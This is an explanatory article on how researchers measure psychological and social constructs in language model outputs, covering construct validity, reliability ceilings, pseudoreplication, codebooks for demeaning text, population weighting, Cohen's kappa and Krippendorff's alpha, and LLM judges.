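# Measuring language model outputs with psychological and social-science constructs

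## What a construct is and what makes a measure of it valid

Researchers and AI companies use terms from psychology and social science to describe text written by language models. They report that one model is more agreeable than another, that a reply sounds hostile, that a set of answers leans left, or that a written chain of reasoning keeps backtracking. These properties can't be counted directly the way words can, so someone has to define the term, choose which features of text count as evidence for it, find people or software to judge the text, and check that the resulting numbers measure what they are supposed to measure. Psychologists have argued about that last step for generations. Most of their vocabulary also applies to language models, but their statistics are harder to apply because they usually assume that many separate people are taking a test.

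Given some text, a language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To produce a reply, the software draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats, so two runs on the same prompt can differ. Each probability depends on all the text so far, so rewording a prompt changes the distribution of replies, sometimes greatly. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, describes a test of whether a model can track a character's mistaken belief. The accuracy of GPT-4, a model from 2023, fell from 97.5% to 0% when an object in the story was put *on* a box instead of *in* it.

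### Constructs, indicators and instruments

A construct is a concept that researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from things they can observe. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, use socioeconomic status as an example. Researchers cannot directly observe a person's standing relative to others, but they can record income, wealth, education and occupation. Each can serve as an indicator, an observable feature that researchers take as evidence of the construct. The simplest measure uses income alone, which would understate the status of an artist with a large fortune and small earnings.

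The instrument is the whole procedure that produces the measurement, including the form, the people who fill it in, and the rule for combining their answers. Small choices in that procedure can change the result. Jacobs and Wallach describe a British benefits system that added up the wages a claimant received in a one-month window. If two monthly paydays fell in the same window, such as 30 March and 29 April, the claimant appeared to earn double and lost benefits.

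For a language model example, take guardedness, a tendency to refuse ambiguous requests and to answer cautiously. An outright refusal is one indicator of it. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, built two instruments for this construct. In one, the models answered questionnaire items about their own tendencies. In the other, they replied to 20 ordinary user prompts, five times each, and 151 people rated a selection of the replies. Both instruments yield a number with the label "guardedness". Whether the two numbers track the same thing is a question for evidence, and the shared label is no help with it. (Measurement theorists split the route from loose idea to finished score into four levels, but these three terms are enough to state the problem.)

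### Constructs in the text and constructs behind it

Some constructs describe the text itself. For example, a researcher might define a sentence as demeaning if it presents a group of people as inferior. Readers can disagree about that definition and about hard cases, so applying it takes judgement, unlike counting words. But once the definition is fixed, they need only the sentence and the conversation around it to decide on a label. The label doesn't depend on whether a model, a novelist or a random-word generator produced the sentence.

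When we call a person agreeable, we suppose that something fairly stable about them makes them accommodating. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as a "postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". A person who has the attribute will, with a stated probability, act in a certain way in a certain situation. When we call a model agreeable, we likewise suppose that something in the system produces accommodating replies and will keep producing them on prompts nobody has tried.

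Suppose two models each write a hundred equally friendly replies. One does so only because of a hidden instruction in the prompt, while the other would do so without any instruction. A measure of how friendly the text is should give both models the same score, but a measure of friendliness as a trait should not, because a trait is a causal construct and, unlike a description of the text, involves a claim about what produced it.

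Ordinary language often doesn't distinguish a pattern in a model's outputs from a disposition behind it. "The model is hostile" can mean that 4% of its replies to a fixed set of prompts contained insults, or that it has a disposition towards hostility which those insults express. A researcher can establish the percentage with careful labelling and then write as though they had also established the disposition, without any further evidence. Some social-science constructs, moreover, are not causes of the things used to measure them. Income is part of what determines socioeconomic status, for example, so a pay rise helps to raise that status. A score for such a construct is often more accurately described as an index of its components than as a measurement of a hidden cause.

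### Reliability and the ceiling it sets

Reliability is how far repeated measurements, or different coders, give the same result. Coders are people who assign labels to text by written rules. Test–retest reliability compares scores from different times, on the assumption that the construct has not changed in between. Jacobs and Wallach describe a statistical model of teacher effectiveness that scored Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience, 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. A person's teaching rarely changes that much in a year. Inter-rater reliability compares the results of different coders. Internal consistency, which researchers commonly report as Cronbach's alpha, compares the items of one questionnaire with each other.

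A measure is valid to the extent that evidence supports interpreting it as the construct it is named after. An instrument can be reliable without being valid. Each ruler reading of a person's height equals the true height plus a small random error, so the average of many readings approaches the true height. Self-reported heights on dating profiles have a systematic error as well. Jacobs and Wallach note from earlier research that men and women both overstate their height there, men more often and by more, so averaging a million profiles would give a very precise estimate that is too high.

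Contreras's questionnaire is a severe case of this problem. Its five scales all had an alpha of at least 0.93, which is excellent by the usual standards, but the models' scores on them had an average correlation of only 0.09 with people's ratings of how the same models behaved.

Could unreliable ratings explain such a low correlation? Random error does pull correlations towards zero, and the size of the pull has a formula. Write each observed score as a true score plus error, $X = T_X + E_X$ and $Y = T_Y + E_Y$. The reliability $r_{xx}$ is the share of the variance in $X$ that comes from $T_X$, and likewise for $r_{yy}$. If the errors have nothing to do with the true scores or with each other, they inflate the variances of $X$ and $Y$ but add nothing to the covariance between them. The observed correlation is then

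$$r = \rho \sqrt{r_{xx} \cdot r_{yy}},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the true scores. Since $\rho$ cannot go beyond 1 in either direction,

$$|r| \le \sqrt{r_{xx} \cdot r_{yy}}.$$

For guardedness, the human ratings had a reliability of 0.62. The questionnaire scores barely changed between runs (Contreras found a stability of at least 0.965 for every scale), so a reasonable value for their reliability is 0.98. If the questionnaire and the raters had measured exactly the same property, the correlation should have been near the ceiling of √(0.62 × 0.98) ≈ 0.78. It was −0.14, and dividing by the ceiling to correct for noise gives only −0.18, so noise in the ratings is a poor explanation for the low correlation. For verbosity, the human ratings were much less reliable, at 0.31, which lowers the ceiling to roughly 0.55, but the observed correlation of 0.40 is more than two-thirds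 of that.

The formula describes the correlation in a whole population, so the correlation in a small sample can exceed the ceiling by chance. It also fails when the two measures share errors. If one lenient coder scores both measures, the leniency can raise both scores together, and the correlation can exceed the ceiling even if the constructs have little in common.

### Kinds of evidence for validity

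Jacobs and Wallach gather seven kinds of validity from several disciplines, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies them to LLM judges, which are language models that researchers prompt to label or score text. Counting stock refusal phrases in a model's replies is a crude measure of guardedness that makes a good test case.

*Face validity* means that the scores look plausible. The phrase count passes this test easily. A measure that fails it is unlikely to pass any other test of validity, but passing is only weak evidence that a measure is valid, because it rests on impression.

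*Content validity* means that the instrument covers the whole construct and nothing outside it. Jacobs and Wallach divide this into three requirements. If people understand the construct differently, the researcher must say which understanding the instrument follows. The instrument must also measure the right features, and it must combine them in a way that matches how they relate to the construct. The phrase count looks weak in the features it measures, because it would miss a vague answer given to avoid a risky question and could count an apology that has nothing to do with caution.

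*Convergent validity* is agreement between different measures of the same construct. Contreras counted refusal markers, and the count correlated −0.42 with human ratings of guardedness. Models that used more refusal phrases tended to strike people as *less* guarded, and Contreras declined to interpret the measure. Even agreement would not have been conclusive, because measures can share a flaw. Jacobs and Wallach point out that COMPAS, a score that American courts use for a defendant's risk of reoffending, would probably agree with other scores that also treat arrests as a stand-in for crimes.

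A measure has *discriminant validity* if it doesn't correlate strongly with measures of different constructs. Many constructs are related, so the test is whether their measures correlate more than that relation would predict. Jacobs and Wallach discuss a health-care algorithm that used patients' costs as a proxy for their needs. Only 18% of the patients it picked for extra care were Black, which made little sense given how much worse Black Americans' health is on average. The costs partly measured access to care. Psychologists often examine convergent and discriminant validity together, in a matrix of correlations among several constructs, each measured by several methods.

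*Predictive validity* is a measure's ability to predict something outside itself that the construct should affect. For example, models whose questionnaire answers indicate verbosity should write longer replies, but Contreras found a correlation of only 0.12 between those answers and words per reply. Testing predictive validity is stricter than what machine-learning researchers usually do. They check whether a classifier reproduces the same kind of label on new examples, which it can do perfectly even when the labels are meaningless.

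A measure has *hypothesis validity* if its scores support something that researchers already have good reason to believe about the construct. Low socioeconomic status is associated with poor health, so people who score low on a measure of status should tend to have worse health. For guardedness, a natural check would be to train a model to decline more requests and see whether its score rises. Jacobs and Wallach acknowledge that the line between hypothesis validity and predictive validity is blurry.

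*Consequential validity* concerns what happens when people use the scores. School districts that judged teachers by their pupils' test results encouraged teaching to the test. Similarly, a developer who trained a model to lower its refusal-phrase count might get a model that refuses in different words, which would make the count an even worse measure of refusal.

Comparing scores across groups, languages or models also requires measurement invariance, which means that respondents with the same amount of the construct have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. Lin mentions models that endorse both "I am an introvert" and "I am an extrovert". A respondent that agrees with everything gains points on any scale where agreeing with most items raises the score, so comparing its average with a human average compares their tendency to agree rather than the construct.

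Lin requires evidence that the thresholds match before anyone compares the average scores of humans and models, meaning that both move from "agree" to "strongly agree" at the same level of the construct. Showing that the same items group together in both groups, or that each item is equally sensitive to the construct in both, is not enough. Comparisons between two models, or two versions of one model, may need the same check.

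### Two accounts of validity

These kinds of evidence don't settle what validity is, and psychologists disagree about it. Cronbach and Meehl argue that researchers validate an interpretation of a test by deriving predictions from it and checking them. They imagine a test X that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough if X is used only to predict sweating. Claiming that X measures proneness to anxiety takes more evidence, because X might measure academic ambition instead. In the example, further checks show that X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and that psychiatric patients with anxiety score highest. X has almost no correlation with social class or vocational aims, which counts against the ambition interpretation.

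A construct gets its meaning from its place in what Cronbach and Meehl call a nomological network, the web of laws that ties constructs to each other and to observations. If a prediction fails, either the test or the theory may be at fault, and the failure alone is not enough to tell which. Even when predictions succeed, the construct is "at best adopted, never demonstrated to be 'correct'".

*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick) widened this view. It applies validity to the meaning of scores and the actions people base on them, and it includes the social consequences of testing in the evidence for validity. Messick names two ways an interpretation can go wrong. The instrument can be too narrow and leave out part of the construct, or too broad, so that something irrelevant affects the scores. For example, a history exam can demand so much reading that it penalises poor readers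 who know their history. In Messick's account, validity comes in degrees and can change as findings arrive, which *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (Messick, 1990) states explicitly.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, reject most of this. They argue that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Correlations with other attributes can suggest this causal link, but they don't make a test valid. Height predicts weight quite well, for example, but a bathroom scale doesn't measure height. Borsboom and colleagues therefore want validation research to study how the attribute affects the scores.

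Borsboom and colleagues' causal account concerns what must be true for a test to be valid, whereas Cronbach and Meehl describe how to find out whether it is. Researchers still need the evidence Cronbach and Meehl describe, because they cannot inspect anxiety directly. Hood (2009), in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*, treats the accounts as potentially complementary, one describing instruments and the other inferences. Hood also points out that the causal account allows for valid tests only if some form of scientific realism is true, roughly the view that successful theories can describe real things that nobody observes.

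The dispute hardly matters for text-defined constructs, but it matters a good deal for traits. A reply contains demeaning content if it fits the definition, and researchers then need to show that this content, and not the mention of a group's name, determines the coders' labels. For traits, Contreras suggests that training after the initial phase may give models a coherent "helpful assistant" self-description without making their behaviour match it. If so, the questionnaire is not a valid measure of guardedness in behaviour under either account, because the predicted correlation is missing and something else causes the answers. The accounts differ when a measure predicts well and nobody knows why. Cronbach and Meehl would let a researcher adopt the trait provisionally. Under the causal account, the measure's validity remains an open question until someone has reason to think that the attribute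 exists in the model and affects the scores.

Lin's practical compromise is to require more evidence for stronger claims. Researchers who use a model to label text need to show that its labels are reliable and accurate. Those who claim that a model works the way a human mind does need much more evidence, including experiments that intervene on the model's internals.

A well-known human questionnaire still needs to be validated for use with language models. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers carried out the validation programme Cronbach and Meehl recommended, and that the validity of many popular measures is unknown even for people.

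### What counts as a subject

A model that fills in a questionnaire a thousand times is still one subject, unlike a thousand people who each fill it in once. Its repeated answers are draws from a single probability distribution, determined by the model and the prompt. Contreras could check this directly for seven of the models, because their providers reveal the probabilities behind each answer. The average over 30 runs matched the average computed from those probabilities almost perfectly, with a mean correlation of 0.999. More runs would have made the estimate of that average more precise without adding any subjects to the sample.

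Treating the runs as separate people is pseudoreplication, and it makes results look more certain than they are. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the standard correction, the design effect $1 + \rho(\bar{n} - 1)$. Here $\bar{n}$ is the average number of answers per model and $\rho$ now stands for how strongly answers from the same model resemble each other. With 25 models, 30 answers each and a $\rho$ of 0.9, the design effect is 27.1, so the 750 answers carry about as much information as 28 independent ones. With a thousand answers per model, the figure would still be about 28. Contreras dealt with this by weighting the runs so that each model counted once, for an effective sample of 25.

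The right unit of analysis depends on the claim. For a claim about how one model behaves on a kind of request, the unit is the prompt, and a researcher needs many different requests. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts a prompt, its paraphrases and every reply to any of them as one cluster, because replies to the same prompt share its topic and difficulty. For a claim about how models differ from each other, the unit is the model, and studies rarely include enough models. *GYROval* puts the usual minimum for the standard corrections at about 50 clusters. With panels of 11 to 20 models, tests that should give false positives 5% of the time give them 8% to 12% of the time. Even with more than 258,000 questionnaire answers, Contreras's 95% interval for verbosity's correlation of 0.40 runs from −0.18 to 0.70.

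A sample of 25 models may amount to fewer than 25 independent cases, since models from one developer tend to share data and training methods. Contreras's models came from 17 developers, so the analysis was repeated with each developer left out in turn, and the five scales mostly stayed the same. But without OpenAI's four models, the similarity between the old and new versions of the verbosity scale fell to 0.61, below the usual 0.95 threshold for calling two versions equivalent.

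## Turning a loose concept into a labelling rule

Political scientists score countries on disputed ideas such as democracy, so they have long thought about how to define what they measure. *Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001) describes four levels from an idea to a score, and *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts them for generative AI.

### Four levels and the steps between them

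The framework starts with the background concept, which is everything people might mean by a word such as "democracy" or "demeaning". ("Concept" is used here as "construct" is in psychology.) Researchers choose among those meanings and write an explicit definition, called the systematized concept. The definition has to connect the idea to things people can observe, so it includes a list of indicators and a rule for combining them. Researchers use the definition to build an instrument, such as guidelines for coders or a trained classifier, and then apply it to a set of texts to get the measurements.

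Wallach and colleagues call these three steps systematization, operationalization and application. They add a fourth process, interrogation, in which researchers check whether the scores and the instrument are valid and revise whatever is at fault. Researchers may also revise a definition because it costs too much to apply.

Writing the definition down separately helps distinguish two kinds of objection. Adcock and Collier imagine a researcher who gives Mexico, before its change of ruling party in 2000, a score of 5 out of 10 for democracy. A critic might think that the score doesn't fit the researcher's definition, or that the definition is bad. They treat only a mismatch between score and definition as a problem of validity. Disputes about definitions also matter, but scholars should settle them with other arguments, including practical ones. For example, someone studying whether democracy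 reduces inequality should leave equality out of the definition of democracy.

Wallach and colleagues apply the validity checks to the definition as well, which seems the safer choice for AI evaluation. Suppose a company defines demeaning text as text that contains one of fifty slurs, and counts those slurs perfectly. The measure is valid by Adcock and Collier's standard, though they could still object that the definition strays too far from what people mean by "demeaning". A customer who reads only that the company has a "valid measure of demeaning text" would not learn of that objection.

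### Defining demeaning text

Wallach and colleagues give the example of a team that wants to measure how much of a system's output demeans social groups. The team first chooses the groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. It then adopts a published definition, under which text is demeaning if it has "dehumanizing or offensive associations" or otherwise threatens people's sense of security or dignity. This definition is still too loose for a coder to apply, because two careful readers could disagree about which associations are offensive.

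The team draws on research in linguistics and social psychology for patterns that coders can find in a sentence. Examples include equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease, describing the group as having an object's qualities, and recommending that others treat its members like animals. Each pattern becomes an indicator, whose value is the number of times the pattern occurs in an output.

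*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) gives a much longer list, with 20 patterns for demeaning text alone. They include ways of stigmatising a group, presenting it as not belonging, reducing it to a single feature and dehumanising it. One pattern is praise, such as saying that members of a group "are so brave in the face of so much adversity". This reduces them to their hardship, and a search for hostile language would miss it.

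Corvi and colleagues also distinguish demeaning a group from stereotyping it (treating some trait as a mark of genuine membership) and from erasing it (for instance, by denying that it exists). They separate all three from most of their effects on people. A coder can see from the text that a reply likens a group to animals, but finding out whether such replies discourage people from joining public debate would require studying those people over time.

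The team still needs a rule for combining the indicators. Wallach and colleagues simply add them up. If $n_k(o)$ is the number of times pattern $k$ occurs in output $o$, and there are $K$ patterns, the score of that output is

$$D(o) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} n_k(o),$$

and the score of a set of outputs is the sum of their scores. This is easy to compute, but it gives an animal comparison the same weight as a remark about someone's bravery. It also ignores how the patterns are spread out. Imagine two systems that each write 1,000 replies. One writes a single reply with 20 demeaning comparisons, while the other writes 20 replies with one comparison each. Both get a total of 20, but the share of replies with any demeaning content is 0.1% for one and 2% for the other. A team worried about how many users will come across such text should report the share.

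Many benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) need a combining rule of this kind. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language model benchmarks, found that 61.2% of those it covered defined what they tested as made up of several parts, while 36.5% treated it as a single whole.

### Writing the instrument

The team next decides who will do the coding. Sociolinguists are good at spotting linguistic patterns, and members of the chosen groups may recognise slights that others overlook. Crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, are probably cheapest but may need more training. Wallach and colleagues recommend guidelines tailored to the coders, with a definition of each pattern, examples, counterexamples and notes on how it looks in different contexts. The team then trains the coders and runs pilot studies to find ambiguities before the main coding starts.

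Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, suggest a layout for codebook entries that both people and models can read. Each entry has a label, a short definition, clarifications of what does and doesn't count, and optional examples of both. In one of their codebooks, on political violence in Pakistan, a clash between two crowds is a riot, but a clash between a crowd and the police generally goes under "violent political demonstration". An entry for one of the demeaning patterns might look like this:

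| Part of the entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Label | ANIMAL_COMPARISON |
| Definition | The reply likens women, people over 40 or people with disabilities to animals. |
| Apply the label if | The comparison is about the whole group, or about one person because they belong to it. Metaphors, similes and jokes count. |
| Do not apply it if | The reply only reports someone else's comparison in order to explain or criticise it. The comparison has nothing to do with the person's group. The reply recommends treating people like animals but doesn't compare them to animals (use ANIMAL_TREATMENT). |
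| Example | "People over 40 are old dogs. Don't bother training them." |
| Counterexample | "Your manager called older staff 'old dogs', which may be age discrimination." |
| Borderline case | A user asks for a message for a friend's fiftieth birthday, and the reply is "Happy birthday, you old goat!" Apply the label, because the comparison rests on age, and add the flag INVITED_JOKE. |
| Counting | Count each separate comparison once, even if it runs over several sentences. |

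Many people would say the birthday message demeans nobody. The entry at least makes the decision visible, and the flag lets the team report its results with and without such jokes. Coders need to see the user's request along with the reply to apply the flag, so the team has to collect both.

### Amounts, instances and populations

A score's meaning depends on which outputs the coders read as well as on the codebook. Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024), in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, propose that every measurement task should fit one template: measure the *amount* of a *concept* in *instances* from a *population*. In their example, the makers of ChatSearch, an imaginary conversational search engine, want to measure the prevalence (amount) of stereotyping (concept) in its responses (instances) to queries from typical users (population).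 Each of the four needs its own definition and procedure. For example, the team has to decide whether an instance is the response alone or the response with its query, since that can change the label.

The population often makes the largest difference. ChatSearch's makers already know from red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour, that the system *can* produce stereotypes. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that estimating prevalence in ordinary use from such prompts would probably give a vast overestimate. To see how vast, write the overall rate as

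$$p = \sum_j w_j\, p_j,$$

where $w_j$ is the share of prompts of type $j$ and $p_j$ is the rate of stereotyping in replies to them. Suppose the rate is 8% for adversarial prompts and 0.05% for ordinary ones, and that one real prompt in a thousand is adversarial. The overall rate is then about 0.058%, and a test that used only adversarial prompts would overstate it nearly 140 times. Neither figure is wrong, but "8% of replies contain stereotypes" is meaningless until the reader knows which prompts produced the replies.

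Sampling real traffic at random avoids this bias, but it is inefficient for rare behaviour. At a rate of 0.058%, a random sample of 1,000 replies has a 56% chance of containing no stereotypes. A team can instead sample each type of prompt separately and combine the results with the formula, if it knows the weights.

A system that hasn't launched has no traffic to sample. Wallach and colleagues point out that prompts from an older system are a poor substitute, because what users type depends on what the system has just told them. Some developers simulate users, but the simulation is another instrument that needs validation. The right population of prompts also depends on the purpose. Adversarial prompts, for example, are a sensible choice for a team that wants to build better filters.

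### What the validity checks could reveal

Wallach and colleagues apply all seven kinds of validity to the demeaning-text measure. The table lists one or two faults that each check might expose.

| Kind of validity | Check | Possible fault |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Ask a colleague whether the definition and procedure look reasonable | No pattern covers common slurs |
| Content | Consult members of the groups, and audit the scoring code | The list omits calling disabled people "inspirational", or a bug leaves one pattern out of the sum |
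| Convergent | Compare the scores with those of a classifier trained to find the same patterns | Coders are misapplying the guidelines |
| Discriminant | Compare the scores with measures of hostility and negative sentiment | Coders are marking anything that sounds angry |
| Hypothesis | See whether demeaning text is a common source of user complaints, as expected | The patterns aren't the ones people find demeaning |
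| Predictive | Use the scores of replies to predict whether the prompts mentioned the groups | The scores have little to do with the groups |
| Consequential | Look at how people use the scores, and at what the work does to coders | A filter blocks replies to disabled users who want help writing about their own lives |

The "inspirational" omission comes from the team's experience evaluating AI systems in industry. People outside the team can find this kind of gap by reading a definition, but few of them could find it in scoring code.

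When a check fails, the team has to work out whether the problem is in the definition or the instrument. Wallach and colleagues suggest repeating the check with a different instrument built on the same definition. If the coders' scores don't match user complaints but a classifier's scores do, the problem is probably in the coding. If neither set of scores matches, the definition is more likely to be wrong, although the assumption about complaints could also be false. The comparison is only informative if the two instruments make different mistakes, and a classifier trained on the same coders' labels will tend to reproduce the coders' mistakes.

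The predictive check in the table is also weaker than it looks. Replies that mention disabled people often follow prompts that mention them, so a program that only counted the word "disabled" would pass easily. The discriminant check would be more useful if the team added a measure of how often replies mention the groups.

### Going straight from a word to a test

Wallach and colleagues argue that AI researchers often build a measurement instrument without first writing down a definition of the concept. Crowdworkers then have to supply the definition themselves. They did so for StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping, and could disagree about whether a true generalisation counts as a stereotype. Less political concepts have the same problem. A test of whether a model reproduces its training data needs a minimum length for a copied passage, and a minimum of 30 tokens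 can give a different answer from a minimum of 50. It also needs a rule for whether a translation counts as a copy.

*What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) compares four codebooks that political scientists and computer scientists use to label protests, and finds that their definitions differ widely. ACLED, a dataset on conflict and protest, requires at least three participants and excludes events where the protesters are violent. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, has no minimum size and includes violent protests. One of the other codebooks counts labour strikes as protests, but ACLED does not. A report that angry young people smashed shop windows can therefore be labelled a protest under one codebook and not under another, and neither label is a mistake.

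Human coders tend to expose such gaps. During a pilot they ask whether strikes count, or how many people make a protest, and the researcher has to decide. A language model prompted with "Classify as protest: yes/no" will usually answer without asking. Halterman and Keith call this silent failure, because the labels look plausible and nothing alerts the researcher that they rest on an unknown definition. They found published studies that had given models bare labels or left out most class definitions.

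### Objections to all this work

Wallach and colleagues reply to several objections they have heard in conversation, including that current evaluations more or less work and everybody uses them. They answer that rough tests are no longer good enough now that companies deploy these systems so widely, and that a common framework would make results easier to compare. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that tests built this way lead to better decisions. Contreras's refusal-phrase count, which contradicted people's judgements, is stronger evidence against relying on rough tests. Still, a crude count may be adequate for a developer who only wants a warning that something changed between two versions of a system.

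The objection that the framework takes too much time and money is harder to dismiss. Wallach and colleagues reply that nobody has to hire social scientists to use it, and that researchers who already think about their assumptions should find it fairly light work. They also concede that getting the field to adopt it will take a lot of effort. For the protest example, Halterman and Keith roughly estimate that a traditional project might spend a year getting a grant, six months on the codebook and six months on coding. They recommend a mixed approach that takes two weeks for the codebook, a day of labelling by hand and $10 to have a model label the rest. A measure of demeaning text with 20 patterns, several groups and paid advisers would take more time and money, but defining the concept need not account for most of it.

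Wallach and colleagues argue that checking an instrument against labelled data, as other researchers say they already do, tests only one narrow kind of validity. A simulation by Halterman and Keith supports this. In the simulation, peaceful protests slightly raised an outcome, such as the vote against a government, and violent events strongly lowered it. Halterman and Keith wanted to estimate the effect of peaceful protests. They generated 10,000 model labels and 1,000 error-free expert labels, and used a standard statistical method to correct the model's errors with the experts' labels. The estimates were right on average when the codebook was complete, but biased in every setting when it didn't mention violence, because the experts had faithfully applied an incomplete definition. A more accurate model made the biased estimates more consistent but didn't remove the bias.

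The simulation was designed to make the missing distinction matter, by giving violence a strong effect on the outcome. Omitting a distinction unrelated to the outcome would do less harm. Halterman and Keith also restrict their argument to tasks where a complete codebook gives every text one correct label, and they suggest that two experts working only from such a codebook should agree almost perfectly. Labelling demeaning text may not meet that standard, because members of the same group can read a reply differently even when they accept the same written rules.

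### Putting the codebook in a prompt

A model may not follow a definition it is given. In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith tested Mistral-7B, a small open model, on sorting news reports from Pakistan into 12 types of political violence. They scored it with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that were correct with the share of true cases it found. The model scored 0.53 with the full codebook and 0.29 with only the category names. Adding one-sentence definitions to the names lowered the score to 0.20.

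So adding definitions alone lowered performance, while the whole codebook, with its clarifications, examples and instructions, gave the best result. Part of the difference may have little to do with meaning, because both of the shortest prompts lacked a reminder to answer with just a label. Removing that reminder from the full prompt cut the score from 0.53 to 0.42. Halterman and Keith caution against drawing general conclusions from one model and one dataset.

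Their other tests give better evidence that the models relied on the category names. Mistral-7B and a small Llama model both did worse when the researchers replaced the names with neutral codes such as LABEL_1, or shuffled them so that each name had another category's definition. The researchers also tested whether the models would follow an arbitrary rule, that a category doesn't apply if the text discusses elephants, only when the rule was present. Both models did poorly. With a different codebook, Mistral-7B labelled a passage about education spending as support for welfare, although the entry for welfare explicitly excluded education.

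Mistral-7B's score on the Pakistan data rose from 0.53 to 0.82 after Halterman and Keith trained it further on about 21,000 reports that people had labelled. Today's leading models are far more capable than the two tested, so these scores are a poor guide to how well a current model would do. The name-swapping and elephant tests are still useful for checking any model, because a researcher who rewrites a definition needs to know whether the labels will change with it.

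## Labelling outputs with people and with language models

Many teams use both people and a language model to apply a codebook. People label a few hundred outputs, and the team checks that they agree with each other. If the model's labels match the people's labels well enough, the model labels the rest.

### Coding by hand

The team draws a sample from the population of outputs it has defined and sets part of the sample aside for training the coders and piloting the codebook. The pilot usually changes the codebook, so the team needs a fresh batch of outputs to test whether the final version works. At least two coders label that batch without seeing each other's labels, which researchers call double coding. Hiding which model wrote each output also helps, since a coder who expects one model to be rude may read its replies less charitably.

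The team should calculate agreement from these independent labels, because coders who have discussed a case tend to give it the same label. Afterwards, the team can resolve disagreements by discussion, or bring in a third coder and take the majority label. Discussion catches slips and misreadings, but it can also let the most senior person decide. If the team keeps the original labels, it can check later whether its results depend on how it resolved the disagreements.

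### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two coders check 200 outputs for demeaning content and produce these labels:

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Coder A: no | 8 | 176 | 184 |
| Total | 16 | 184 | 200 |

They agree on 184 outputs, or 92%. A program that always answered "no" would also agree with coder A on 184 outputs.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with $p_e$, the agreement expected if each coder handed out labels at random while keeping their own overall rates of "yes" and "no":

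$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Each coder says yes 8% of the time, so

$$p_e = 0.08^2 + 0.92^2 = 0.8528, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.92 - 0.8528}{1 - 0.8528} \approx 0.46.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The program that always answers "no" gets 0.

The value is low because the label is rare. Two coders who each say "no" 92% of the time will agree on more than 85% of outputs by chance, so careful reading can add less than 15 percentage points. If the label had been common, with both coders marking 92 outputs yes and 92 no, the same 16 splits would have given a kappa of 0.84. Most of the agreement in the original table comes from outputs that neither coder found demeaning. The coders agreed on only 8 of the 24 outputs that at least one of them marked yes.

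Kappa depends on how common the label is, so comparing kappas from samples with very different rates can mislead, and publishing the whole table is best. Kappa is also imprecise when the label is rare. The usual large-sample formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.23 to 0.68 here, so the team might want to add outputs that are more likely to be demeaning and reweight the results.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

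$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement, 16 out of 200 or 0.08. $D_e$ is the chance that two labels drawn at random from the pool of all 400 would differ. The pool contains 32 yeses and 368 noes, so $D_e = 2 \times 32 \times 368 / (400 \times 399) \approx 0.148$, and alpha is also about 0.46. Alpha is more flexible than kappa because it works with more than two coders and with missing labels, and on an ordered scale it can count a disagreement between 4 and 5 as smaller than one between 1 and 5.

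### When coders disagree about the concept

Now suppose that in all 16 splits, coder A said yes and coder B said no. Kappa would barely change, from 0.46 to 0.47, but the explanation would probably be different. Splits in both directions could come from lapses of attention, whereas 16 in one direction suggest that A has a broader idea of what counts as demeaning.

To separate noise from differences in how coders read the concept, a team can have them label some outputs again a few weeks later. Coders who contradict their own earlier labels are adding noise. If each coder repeats their earlier answers and they still differ from each other, they are probably reading the concept differently, and the team should look at which outputs divide them. The disagreements may cluster on one kind of reply, such as jokes about age, which the team could settle by adding a rule to the codebook. They may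 instead follow the coders' backgrounds. If older coders find the jokes demeaning and younger ones don't, the result of a majority vote depends on how many of each the team recruited.

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, distinguish two reasons for collecting human labels. Some researchers need one label per item to train or evaluate a model, and care about what the coders have in common. Others study how coders disagree, and pushing coders to agree may remove what these researchers want to measure. For a contested concept such as demeaning language, a team can report the share of coders who judged each output demeaning, or separate rates for different groups of coders, alongside any single label.

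### Prompting a model to do the coding

The prompt for an LLM judge typically contains the codebook entry, the user's request, the reply to label and an instruction to answer in a fixed format. Researchers often set the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, to zero so that repeated runs give similar answers.

Software then has to turn the judge's text into a label, which can introduce errors. A program that searches for the word "yes" will miscount an answer such as "Yes, it mentions an animal, but the label does not apply." Some researchers avoid parsing by taking whichever permitted answer has the highest probability. Judges also sometimes refuse to answer, or a content filter blocks the text. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) describes one study that discarded the texts its filter blocked and another that kept asking until the model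 gave a number. Either choice can bias the results if the blocked texts differ from the rest, as they probably do in a study of demeaning language.

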